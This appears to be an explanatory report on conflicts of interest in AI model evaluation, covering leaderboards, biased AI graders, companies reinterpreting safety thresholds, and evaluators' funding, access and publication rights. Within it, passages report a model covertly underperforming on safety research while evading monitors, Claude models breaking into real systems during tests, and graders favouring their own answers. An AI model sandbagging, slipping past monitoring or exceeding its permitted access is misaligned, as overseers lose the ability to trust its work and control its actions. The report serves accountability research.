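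Arena is probably right that luck fades as votes accumulate. But a company that tests 27 variants also learns which one voters like best, and that advantage remains. Arena considers this legitimate, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. However, voters may like a friendly style that doesn't improve the model's other work, and the company may not release the variant that won. In April 2025 Meta's Maverick model reached second place on the leaderboard, and users were puzzled to find it less impressive than its rank suggested. According to a news story, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one they could use.

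Private testing also gives companies data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the test data on the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights together had received 29.7%. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that the result is weak evidence about the leaderboard because the related test is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI model. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but companies with more data still have more opportunity to fit their models to the test.

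Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, as the researchers disclosed, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena said it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if a company had tested more than ten variants at once. Its plans did not include the researchers' main proposal, to publish every score permanently. The programmer Willison complained that Arena's first response had not addressed this proposal. Selective publication can bias a ranking even if every vote is honest, but how much it did so here remains disputed.

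Companies also choose how to present their rivals' scores. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, Fortune (2026) saved copies of the announcement as it changed. On one test, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. The score for OpenAI's own older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell and then recovered. Astra's score on a reasoning test rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99%. The test's creator had measured 99.9%, using a powerful set-up. OpenAI replied that it always checks results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. The changes look more like hurried checking than bias, since they did not consistently favour OpenAI.

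### When an AI model marks the answers

Human votes are slow to collect, so companies often have an AI model grade the answers instead. If the grading model comes from the company whose model is being tested, it may prefer answers that resemble its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) examined this effect. Compared with human judges, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers cautioned that they had too little data to be sure the effect was real.

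Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found stronger evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They trained models to recognise their own writing, and the models' preference for it grew as their recognition improved. All of these models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. But even a modest preference matters in a close comparison. If human judges would split evenly between two models, a grader whose bias adds ten percentage points to one model's win rate would report a 60–40 win.

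In a safety test, the model used as a grader may also share the weaknesses of the model it is grading. If both are wrong about the same point of virology, the grader will mark the other model's mistake as correct, or fail to identify that a dangerous answer would work. This would happen even if the grader had no bias toward its own style.

Some marking errors come from poor method rather than a preference for any company. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI markers judge the quality of sources in AI-written news answers. Markers that the researchers had calibrated against human experts agreed with experts far more than an ordinary leading model did, and rewriting the ordinary model's instructions did not close the gap. Most of the researchers work at Forum AI, which builds calibrated markers, so they too have an interest in this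 conclusion. A developer can test for both poor method and favouritism by having people mark a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and by repeating the marking with a rival's model as the marker.

### Changing the pass mark

Companies have also changed or reinterpreted their safety rules around the time of a release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* collects cases from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these commitments and favours stricter rules.

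In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater risk in models that carry out tasks on their own. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time on the test. That single score is weak evidence that xAI aimed to land just under the limit. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 is better evidence of bias, because xAI had set the limit, seen a failing score and then relied on an exception that suited its launch.

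In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards in case the model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators found no ambiguity in the rule. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and stood to gain from its interpretation, and no independent body could settle the matter before the launch.

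The same month, Google released an update to its Gemini 3 Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first said that its tests of the older model still applied, and later that it had run further tests and found the update safe. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the Midas Project took as a sign that the update had been running on a new model all along. If Google did run the extra tests, its failure was not publishing them with the update, which left outsiders unable to tell whether it had run them.

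In February 2026 Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but his account is still valuable because outsiders can usually only infer such pressure from a company's financial interests.

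A company can have reasons other than bias for changing a threshold. Companies wrote the first thresholds before their models were close to reaching them, so some were bound to be poorly set. A weaker rule can also make testing more honest, because staff have less reason to explain away a bad result if it no longer forces the company to stop. The public then gets a more accurate warning, but the company is less committed to acting on it.

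### What safety reports leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 183 evaluations that appeared after release. The developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental effects had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. But only the developers could report on matters such as the origin of their training data, and in interviews they said they often gave such reporting low priority unless customers or regulators wanted it.

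The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2025). It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. Even these three usually failed to explain how a test related to the risk it was supposed to measure.

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. To find out, someone has to compare the public report with what the company knew privately. METR was able to do this at Anthropic in 2026.

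Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

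*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one, which was less certain. In the private text, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

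In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the review, concluded from the published documents that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

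This is among the clearest evidence of a company's public report leaning towards reassurance. The public statement was not false, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out the company's own doubt about whether it had passed the relevant threshold. The case does not show that anyone rigged a test. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had become too easy for its models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so the company had to rely more on judgement. Anthropic had also written down its doubts and let METR read them, although it redacted much of the evidence behind a separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

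METR had criticised the method of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, on a related point. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the report overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before AI could do all the research by itself. METR also warned that surveys of the kind Anthropic had used tend to produce poorly calibrated answers. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR took the expected changes into account in its review.

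### Unfavourable results that companies published themselves

The August report also contained bad news that Anthropic could have kept quiet. The company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier connected with known chemical and biological weapons. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would reveal them all.

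*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI described it as research to make models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and the company could not find the exact cause. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this, so publishing it is good evidence that OpenAI does not suppress every embarrassing finding. A company that uses such a model to help write safety tests could end up with weaker tests without anyone intending it.

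Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real, even though it could have blamed only the configuration error, which was a serious fault in the tests. It found no attempt at concealment by the models. These disclosures are weaker evidence of candour than OpenAI's, since the owners of the affected systems might have discovered the break-ins anyway.

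In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results that August. This reversed the usual conflict of interest, because each company could gain by making a competitor look bad. Yet Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models, though it found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models were good at following the right instructions when a user's request conflicted with the developer's. It also found that they refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. The praise is more convincing than if each company had been describing its own models. The criticisms are harder to weigh, because each company had developed its tests on its own models and knew less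 about how to get the best results from the other's.

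## What conflicts of interest do outside evaluators have?

OpenAI and Anthropic were each examining a rival when they tested each other's models, but most outside evaluators need something from the company whose model they test. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the company usually either invites an outside evaluator in or commissions and pays one. Either way, the company sets the terms and can choose someone else next time. An evaluator may also rely on the company for free use of its models, have donors who own part of the company, or employ people who hope to work there.

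These ties matter most when the evaluator designs the test, because outsiders can prove that a score was made up far more easily than that a design choice was biased.

### Fees and the hope of another contract

Suppose an evaluator has found a serious problem with a model and can either report it plainly or play it down. Let F be the value of the business it hopes to do with the company in future, and r the amount by which a bad report lowers the chance of getting that business. A frank report then costs the evaluator rF on average. If the evaluator plays the problem down, someone may later expose the report as lax. Let q be the chance of that, and R the damage to the evaluator in lost clients and reputation. Looking only at its own interest, the evaluator does better with a frank report when

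qR > rF.

In an invented example, an evaluator could win $20 million in future business, and a bad report lowers the chance of getting it by 30 percentage points. A frank report therefore costs the evaluator $6 million on average. Being exposed for a lax report would cost it $50 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, a lax report costs $5 million on average, which is less than the cost of being frank. At 20%, it costs $10 million, which is more. The two costs are equal when the chance of exposure is 12%.

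The fee for the current job does not appear in the formula, because the evaluator gets it whatever the report concludes. A fee that depended on the result would worsen the conflict of interest. In the example, a $2 million bonus for a favourable report would raise the balance point from 12% to 16%. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out such payments. Apollo also refuses separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and takes people with a financial interest in the company off the evaluation.

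Apollo charges companies a market rate. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, at least until the field has developed enough for other mechanisms to look promising. That position is reasonable, but none of Apollo's rules can remove the underlying conflict of interest, because an evaluator that depends on fees will always want more work.

The chance of exposure, q, is probably low for AI tests. Companies replace their models within months, so few people repeat an old test, and anyone who tried might need access that only the company can give. The damage, R, is also limited, because a small evaluator can't lose more than it has, much like the firms in Shavell's model of liability. If exposure could cost it only $20 million, frank reporting would be the more profitable choice only when the chance of exposure was above 30%.

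The value of r depends on how the company reacts to criticism. A company with many evaluators to choose from can easily drop a strict one. But a clean report from an evaluator known to be lenient has little credibility, so a company that wants customers and regulators to believe its results may prefer an evaluator that sometimes finds fault. In that case, r could be close to zero.

Few evaluators probably make this calculation deliberately. As with a company's own test team, the pressure is more likely to affect small judgement calls.

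### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside the company with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. These planned investments do not show how much Accenture will earn from Anthropic.

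Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money ought to come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet. It is unusual for a company to criticise its own arrangement on the day it announces it, but disclosing the conflict does not reduce it.

Accenture's relationship with Anthropic goes beyond the fee. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The group is meant to help other businesses adopt AI, with a practice built around Claude. If Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe, it could annoy Anthropic and put off its own clients.

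Suppose the evaluator in the invented example also has a $200 million consulting practice that depends on the company's models, and a bad report lowers its chance of keeping that work by five percentage points. The expected cost of a frank report rises from $6 million to $16 million, and the balance point rises from 12% to 32%. But a large consultancy also has more to lose in a scandal, because clients in other fields would hear about it. If exposure would cost it $200 million, the balance point falls to 8%. Accenture therefore has more reason to be lenient because of its other business with Anthropic, but also more reason to be careful because of its size and reputation. Nobody outside the two companies has the figures to say which reason is stronger.

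Four weeks after the agreement, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The same post names Accenture as an evaluator, along with METR and SecureBio. Accenture may well be financially independent, since it works in many industries and would survive the loss of Anthropic. Its operational independence is more doubtful because it uses Claude Code on such a scale.

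There are also arguments for choosing Accenture. Anthropic says that the consultancy understands how businesses use AI in practice, and a small research group may not. Accenture can also hire at a scale that few nonprofits can match. Until somebody sets up another source of funding, Anthropic may have to pay for an evaluation this large itself.

### Selling other things to the company

Some evaluators also sell AI companies data for training their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses businesses such as Scale AI, which supply this data and also publish rankings of models. It argues that doing both gives a business an incentive to design tests that highlight its clients' strengths.

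This could happen without anyone leaking an answer. Suppose a company buys thousands of worked examples in tax law, and its model becomes good at tax law. The seller then publishes a test of professional skills, and a third of the questions are about tax because that is what its experts know. The client's model does well, and every question is fair. The paper suggests that such businesses publish a statement of their financial ties and separate the two divisions, as banks have to do. Separation would stop the sales staff from pressuring the test designers, but it might not help if both divisions use the same experts.

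Apollo Research also sells a tool for monitoring AI systems, which its published norms do not mention. The norms' ban on grants and investments from companies Apollo evaluates does not cover ordinary sales. If a company that Apollo tests also buys the tool, Apollo has more to lose from a harsh report. The tool could also give Apollo a reason to write harsher reports, since findings that AI models deceive people help to sell a tool that catches them. Neither risk is evidence that Apollo has slanted a test, but a public list of the tool's customers would let readers judge the first risk.

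SecureBio helped Anthropic develop the long virology tasks used on Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic now names it as an outside evaluator. If SecureBio assesses what Anthropic concludes from those tasks, it will be reviewing its own work. That would be a conflict even without any financial tie, because people are slow to find faults in a test they wrote. But SecureBio also knows better than almost anyone what a score on those tasks means. It could therefore explain the test while someone else judges whether it was good enough.

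### Free models and access

METR avoids most of these problems by not charging AI companies, and it says it has not accepted funding from them. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI.

METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, so free tokens are a gift of the company's product. METR uses them for engineering and research as well as for evaluations. Adan and colleagues note that companies also offer such credits to other safety researchers. They count an evaluation as independent only if it is free of undue influence from both the developer and the infrastructure supplier, which for METR can be the same company.

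METR probably depends less on AI companies for tokens than for access. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could pay for at least some of its own use of public models. But donations can't buy an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or a company's internal records. Only the company can supply these, and METR could not do its most valuable work without them. An evaluator that takes no fees can therefore still have a large F in the formula, because F then stands for the value of future access.

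METR's access has grown. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement that companies had given METR compute credits and some non-public access, but that METR did not yet have formal arrangements with them. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees.

METR's writing about Anthropic is the best evidence on whether this dependence has made METR lenient. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and Anthropic still expanded its access eight months later. In November METR also found fault with the August report. In this case the risk of losing access over criticism seems to have been small. But by then Anthropic had publicly committed itself to outside assessment, so dropping a critic would have been embarrassing. A company without such a commitment could choose not to invite METR back, and the public might never find out.

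Evaluators can also work without official access. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone worried that assessors depend on their relationships with the companies they assess. A member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, agreed that this was concerning but said Redwood was mostly not in that position, because losing its official relationships would be "by no means an existential threat". Redwood can therefore be blunt. However, an evaluator working only from public models and documents will miss some of what METR sees.

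### Donors with a stake in AI companies

If an evaluator is funded by donations, its conflicts of interest depend on who the donors are. METR can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule matters because those employees often own valuable shares and some of them support AI safety work. As worded on METR's funding page, however, the rule applies to employees but not explicitly to investors or to former employees who have kept their shares.

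In a post on X, the critic Kevin Bass (2026) claimed that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" because it depends on Anthropic's success through Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Bass, the foundation holds Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and funds most of the organisations around METR.

METR's funding page contradicts the claim about the payroll and does not name Good Ventures as a donor. It lists the Audacious Project (which provided METR's first large grant), several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. But the list ends with "many others", gives no amounts, and includes pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, whose original donors readers cannot identify. So the page does not support Bass's claim, but it does not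 rule out money from Good Ventures either.

METR has some older links to Anthropic through funders. METR began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures on its giving, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to that centre. Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic himself. METR's current list of funders also includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Schmidt Sciences is on the list too, and its co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in the same round. Either man may have sold his shares since.

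A rough calculation suggests that a financial link to an AI company need not influence an evaluator much. If Bass's figure is right, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Good Ventures $77 million, more than METR raised in those six months. But if METR could expect to receive 1% of the foundation's wealth in future grants, a report that caused such a fall would cost METR only about $770,000, compared with the $6 million that the evaluator in the fee example would lose by being frank. The danger would be greater if a donor withdrew its support to punish METR for a particular report. Having many donors protects against that, provided that no single one gives most of the money.

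Bass also accuses the same network of exaggerating the dangers of AI, which would be a bias in the other direction. This accusation deserves to be taken seriously because METR's stated mission starts from the belief that humanity could lose control of AI, and some of its donors presumably give because they share that belief. A finding that AI is harmless would make METR's work seem less urgent. The two pressures can coexist, because a report that describes AI as very dangerous and one company as unusually responsible would suit both a worried donor and an investor in that company. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports does not fit that pattern.

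### Shares, jobs and friends

Individual evaluators have interests of their own, of which shares are the easiest to deal with. If someone leaves an AI company to join an evaluator and keeps $2 million of the company's shares, a report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost that person $20,000. Apollo's rule of taking such people off the evaluation solves the problem with little disruption, unless the shareholder is the only person who understands the test.

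Conflicts over future jobs are harder to handle, because nobody has to declare that they hope to work for an AI company. AI companies need people who can test models, and evaluators train them. An analyst who wants to work at a company in two years may avoid upsetting it now. The evaluator's own calculation does not prevent this, because if a lax report comes to light later, the evaluator suffers the damage R, but the analyst who wrote it may already have left, perhaps for that company.

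*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends borrowing several safeguards from older auditing professions, including public registers of conflicts and cooling-off periods before people move between an auditor and a company it audits. But the field is small, and a long cooling-off period would keep some former company staff out of evaluation altogether. Evaluators would then lose people who know how models are trained and where a company might have done less than it should.

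Bass writes that the people in these organisations "just shuffle between" them, and the careers of a few well-known people fit his description. Ajeya Cotra, now on METR's technical staff, spent years at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-led before he went to Anthropic. Yet she publicly concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Her case shows that people with a shared background can still reach unwelcome conclusions, but one example is little evidence of how often that background softens their conclusions.

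Embedded evaluation will bring evaluators and company employees even closer. Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions and speak directly to employees. They will also eat lunch with those employees and hear their reasons for making compromises. A company could rotate evaluators before they become too attached, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, warns that rotation breaks continuity and that each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

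### A shared outlook

Even evaluators with no financial or personal ties to a company may agree with it about what is worth testing. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation is exposed to "industry and ideological capture". In their view, the field has developed around a few leading companies and catastrophic risks, and gives too little attention to what happens when ordinary organisations use AI to make decisions about people. If the companies and their evaluators all worry about engineered viruses, hacking and loss of control, they will build good tests for those risks but may never write one for unfair treatment of job applicants, and rules about fees would not reveal the gap.

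In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva also warn that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Their example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did, even if the auditors were completely honest.

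Kalkar and three colleagues, who make this argument, have interests too. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also work at Humane Intelligence. They want evaluation to cover many more uses of AI, which would create more work for organisations like theirs. However, their proposed remedy does not favour them, because lawmakers would set the criteria for which systems need an outside evaluation, and evaluators would not decide which risks call for regulation.

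A shared outlook also has some advantages. Someone who dismisses catastrophic risks is unlikely to spend years learning how to test for them, and people who fear AI have a reason to be hard on the companies that build it. But they may trust one company more than the others because it talks about the same dangers. Evaluators from other fields, such as medicine or consumer protection, would be less likely to do that and would probably test for different things.

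### The rules evaluators have written for themselves

In 2025 a group of evaluators formed the AI Evaluator Forum and published AEF-1, a standard by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the standard requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* draws on the forum's work and recommends that evaluators have full editorial control over their reports, disclose and manage their conflicts, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the companies they assess and payments that depend on the result.

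Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the forum, including METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and the AI testing nonprofit Transluce. The European AI Office has endorsed the main provisions, which gives them some outside backing, but the office is also a METR client. Professions often begin by writing their own rules, and the members know best where the pressure comes from. However, they also have a reason to write rules they already meet. For example, a nonprofit funded by donations can easily meet a condition about fees, but a ban on free tokens would hurt it.

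Disclosure is the easiest of these conditions to satisfy and perhaps the least powerful. METR promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove in the affected report. Readers then know to be careful but not how far to adjust their view, because they cannot tell whether METR's use of free tokens, for example, changed what it wrote. The condition on editorial control is stronger because it stops the company from rewriting a finding, though evaluators and companies still disagree about how much control over publication it implies.

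Evaluators may also soften a report for fear of a lawsuit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests protecting them from liability for testing within the agreed scope and for reporting their findings through the agreed process. In the formula, the fear of being sued adds to what an evaluator expects to lose by being frank, so legal protection has the same effect as a smaller F.

The condition on commercial ties would have the largest effect if companies applied it strictly. Accenture would probably fail it because it has a joint business group and thousands of staff trained on Claude. Apollo might have to choose between selling its monitoring tool to a company and testing that company's models. The work would then fall to organisations that rely on donations, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes such support as unpredictable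 and too small to sustain the field. METR, a well-known evaluator, has raised $71 million, but a new group with no reputation would find it much harder to turn down a company's money.

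## Who controls what outside evaluators can see and publish?

An evaluator funded by donations can turn down an AI company's money, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives it access. The company usually decides which evaluators to invite, which version of the model they see, how long they have to test it, and how much of their reports the public can read. Those decisions can change what an evaluator concludes even if nobody alters a score.

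### How access limits the tests an evaluator can design

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how far an evaluator can look inside a model.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the version that everyone can use | Safeguards may hide what the model can do, and any warning comes after the launch |
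| Black-box | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Results depend heavily on which prompts the evaluator tries |
| Grey-box | Also see how likely the model thinks each next word is, and train it further on chosen examples | An evaluator could work out parts of the model's design |
| White-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity, and test its safety filters separately | A leak could do the most damage |

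A black-box evaluator has to keep querying a model until a behaviour appears. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some question once in 10,000 attempts. If the evaluator asks 1,000 times, the chance of seeing that answer at least once is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 attempts. With grey-box access, the evaluator can look up the probability of each word in the dangerous answer and multiply these together to get the chance of that answer. The method works only for wording the evaluator has thought of, but it makes some tests practical that would otherwise take too many attempts.

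Refusals are another obstacle. When a model declines to explain how to grow a virus, it may lack the knowledge or it may be following its safety training. The company can help evaluators find out which by supplying a version without that training. If it doesn't, an evaluator with grey-box access can try to train the refusals away, while one with black-box access can only keep rewording the question.

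Some risks depend on how the company behaves, so an evaluator with full access to the model would still miss them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and internal documents. An evaluator would need such records to check, for example, whether the company monitors all use of its models by its own staff. The labels are not yet standard, so a report should list exactly what the evaluator received. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* counts custom training of the model as outside-the-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box.

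It also matters when evaluators get access. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model comes too late for some of the worst risks. Its example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from more embedded work, but the timing of the attack supports its argument regardless.

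Evaluators also often have very little time. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, whereas the European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In a few days, an evaluator can run tests it already has and try some obvious prompts, but it can't write a new test, debug it and run it again. Short access therefore restricts test design even when the company doesn't formally restrict it. With longer access, the company has to supervise the evaluators for longer and may have to delay a launch. The model may also change during those weeks, making the tested version different from the released one.

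Companies also decide how much to reveal about their own tests. They can hand over full records, describe their methods or give only a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation, a formal assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR couldn't check this, but a company takes a bigger risk by signing a false statement than by saying nothing.

Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a small update. A large jump in ability calls for grey-box access and substantial information, and white-box access suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result. The scheme gives companies and evaluators common terms, but somebody still has to decide whether an update is small. Google and its critics disagreed about that when Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think.

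### What evaluators agreed to before 2026

OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025). One extract requires the evaluator to get written approval before publishing anything, and treats whatever it discovers with an unreleased model as confidential. Another makes the contract's terms confidential. If both clauses bind an evaluator, they could prevent it from publishing a finding and from telling readers about the rule that blocked publication.

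OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause did not limit it to those grounds. METR and Apollo published detailed reports under this system, so OpenAI allowed some scrutiny. But readers can't see what evaluators cut or never wrote because they expected a refusal.

The same post describes a better arrangement for designing one test. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its method instead. It changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI kept control of the test, but readers could see where the outsiders disagreed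 with the company.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators much more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI promised "editorial independence" within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

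On 22 September OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw, because attackers could use the published details. It is harder to justify when an assessor finds that the company ignored its own rules, since an attacker gains little from knowing that. If the delay has no fixed end, a slow fix could also postpone a warning until after the model's launch.

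The companies were less generous in private negotiations than in their public promises. Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

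Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve their reports while the firms learned how its models work. These firms could include Accenture, which Anthropic had appointed a month earlier. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed only secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

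Anthropic's answer partly confirms the story, because a right to sign off on a report is a form of editorial control. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a model, but Anthropic could correct factual errors without being able to block the report. Stan adds that Reuters saw one contract stating that companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without company consent. If so, a company can give evaluators access along with much stronger rights.

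### What METR could publish about Anthropic

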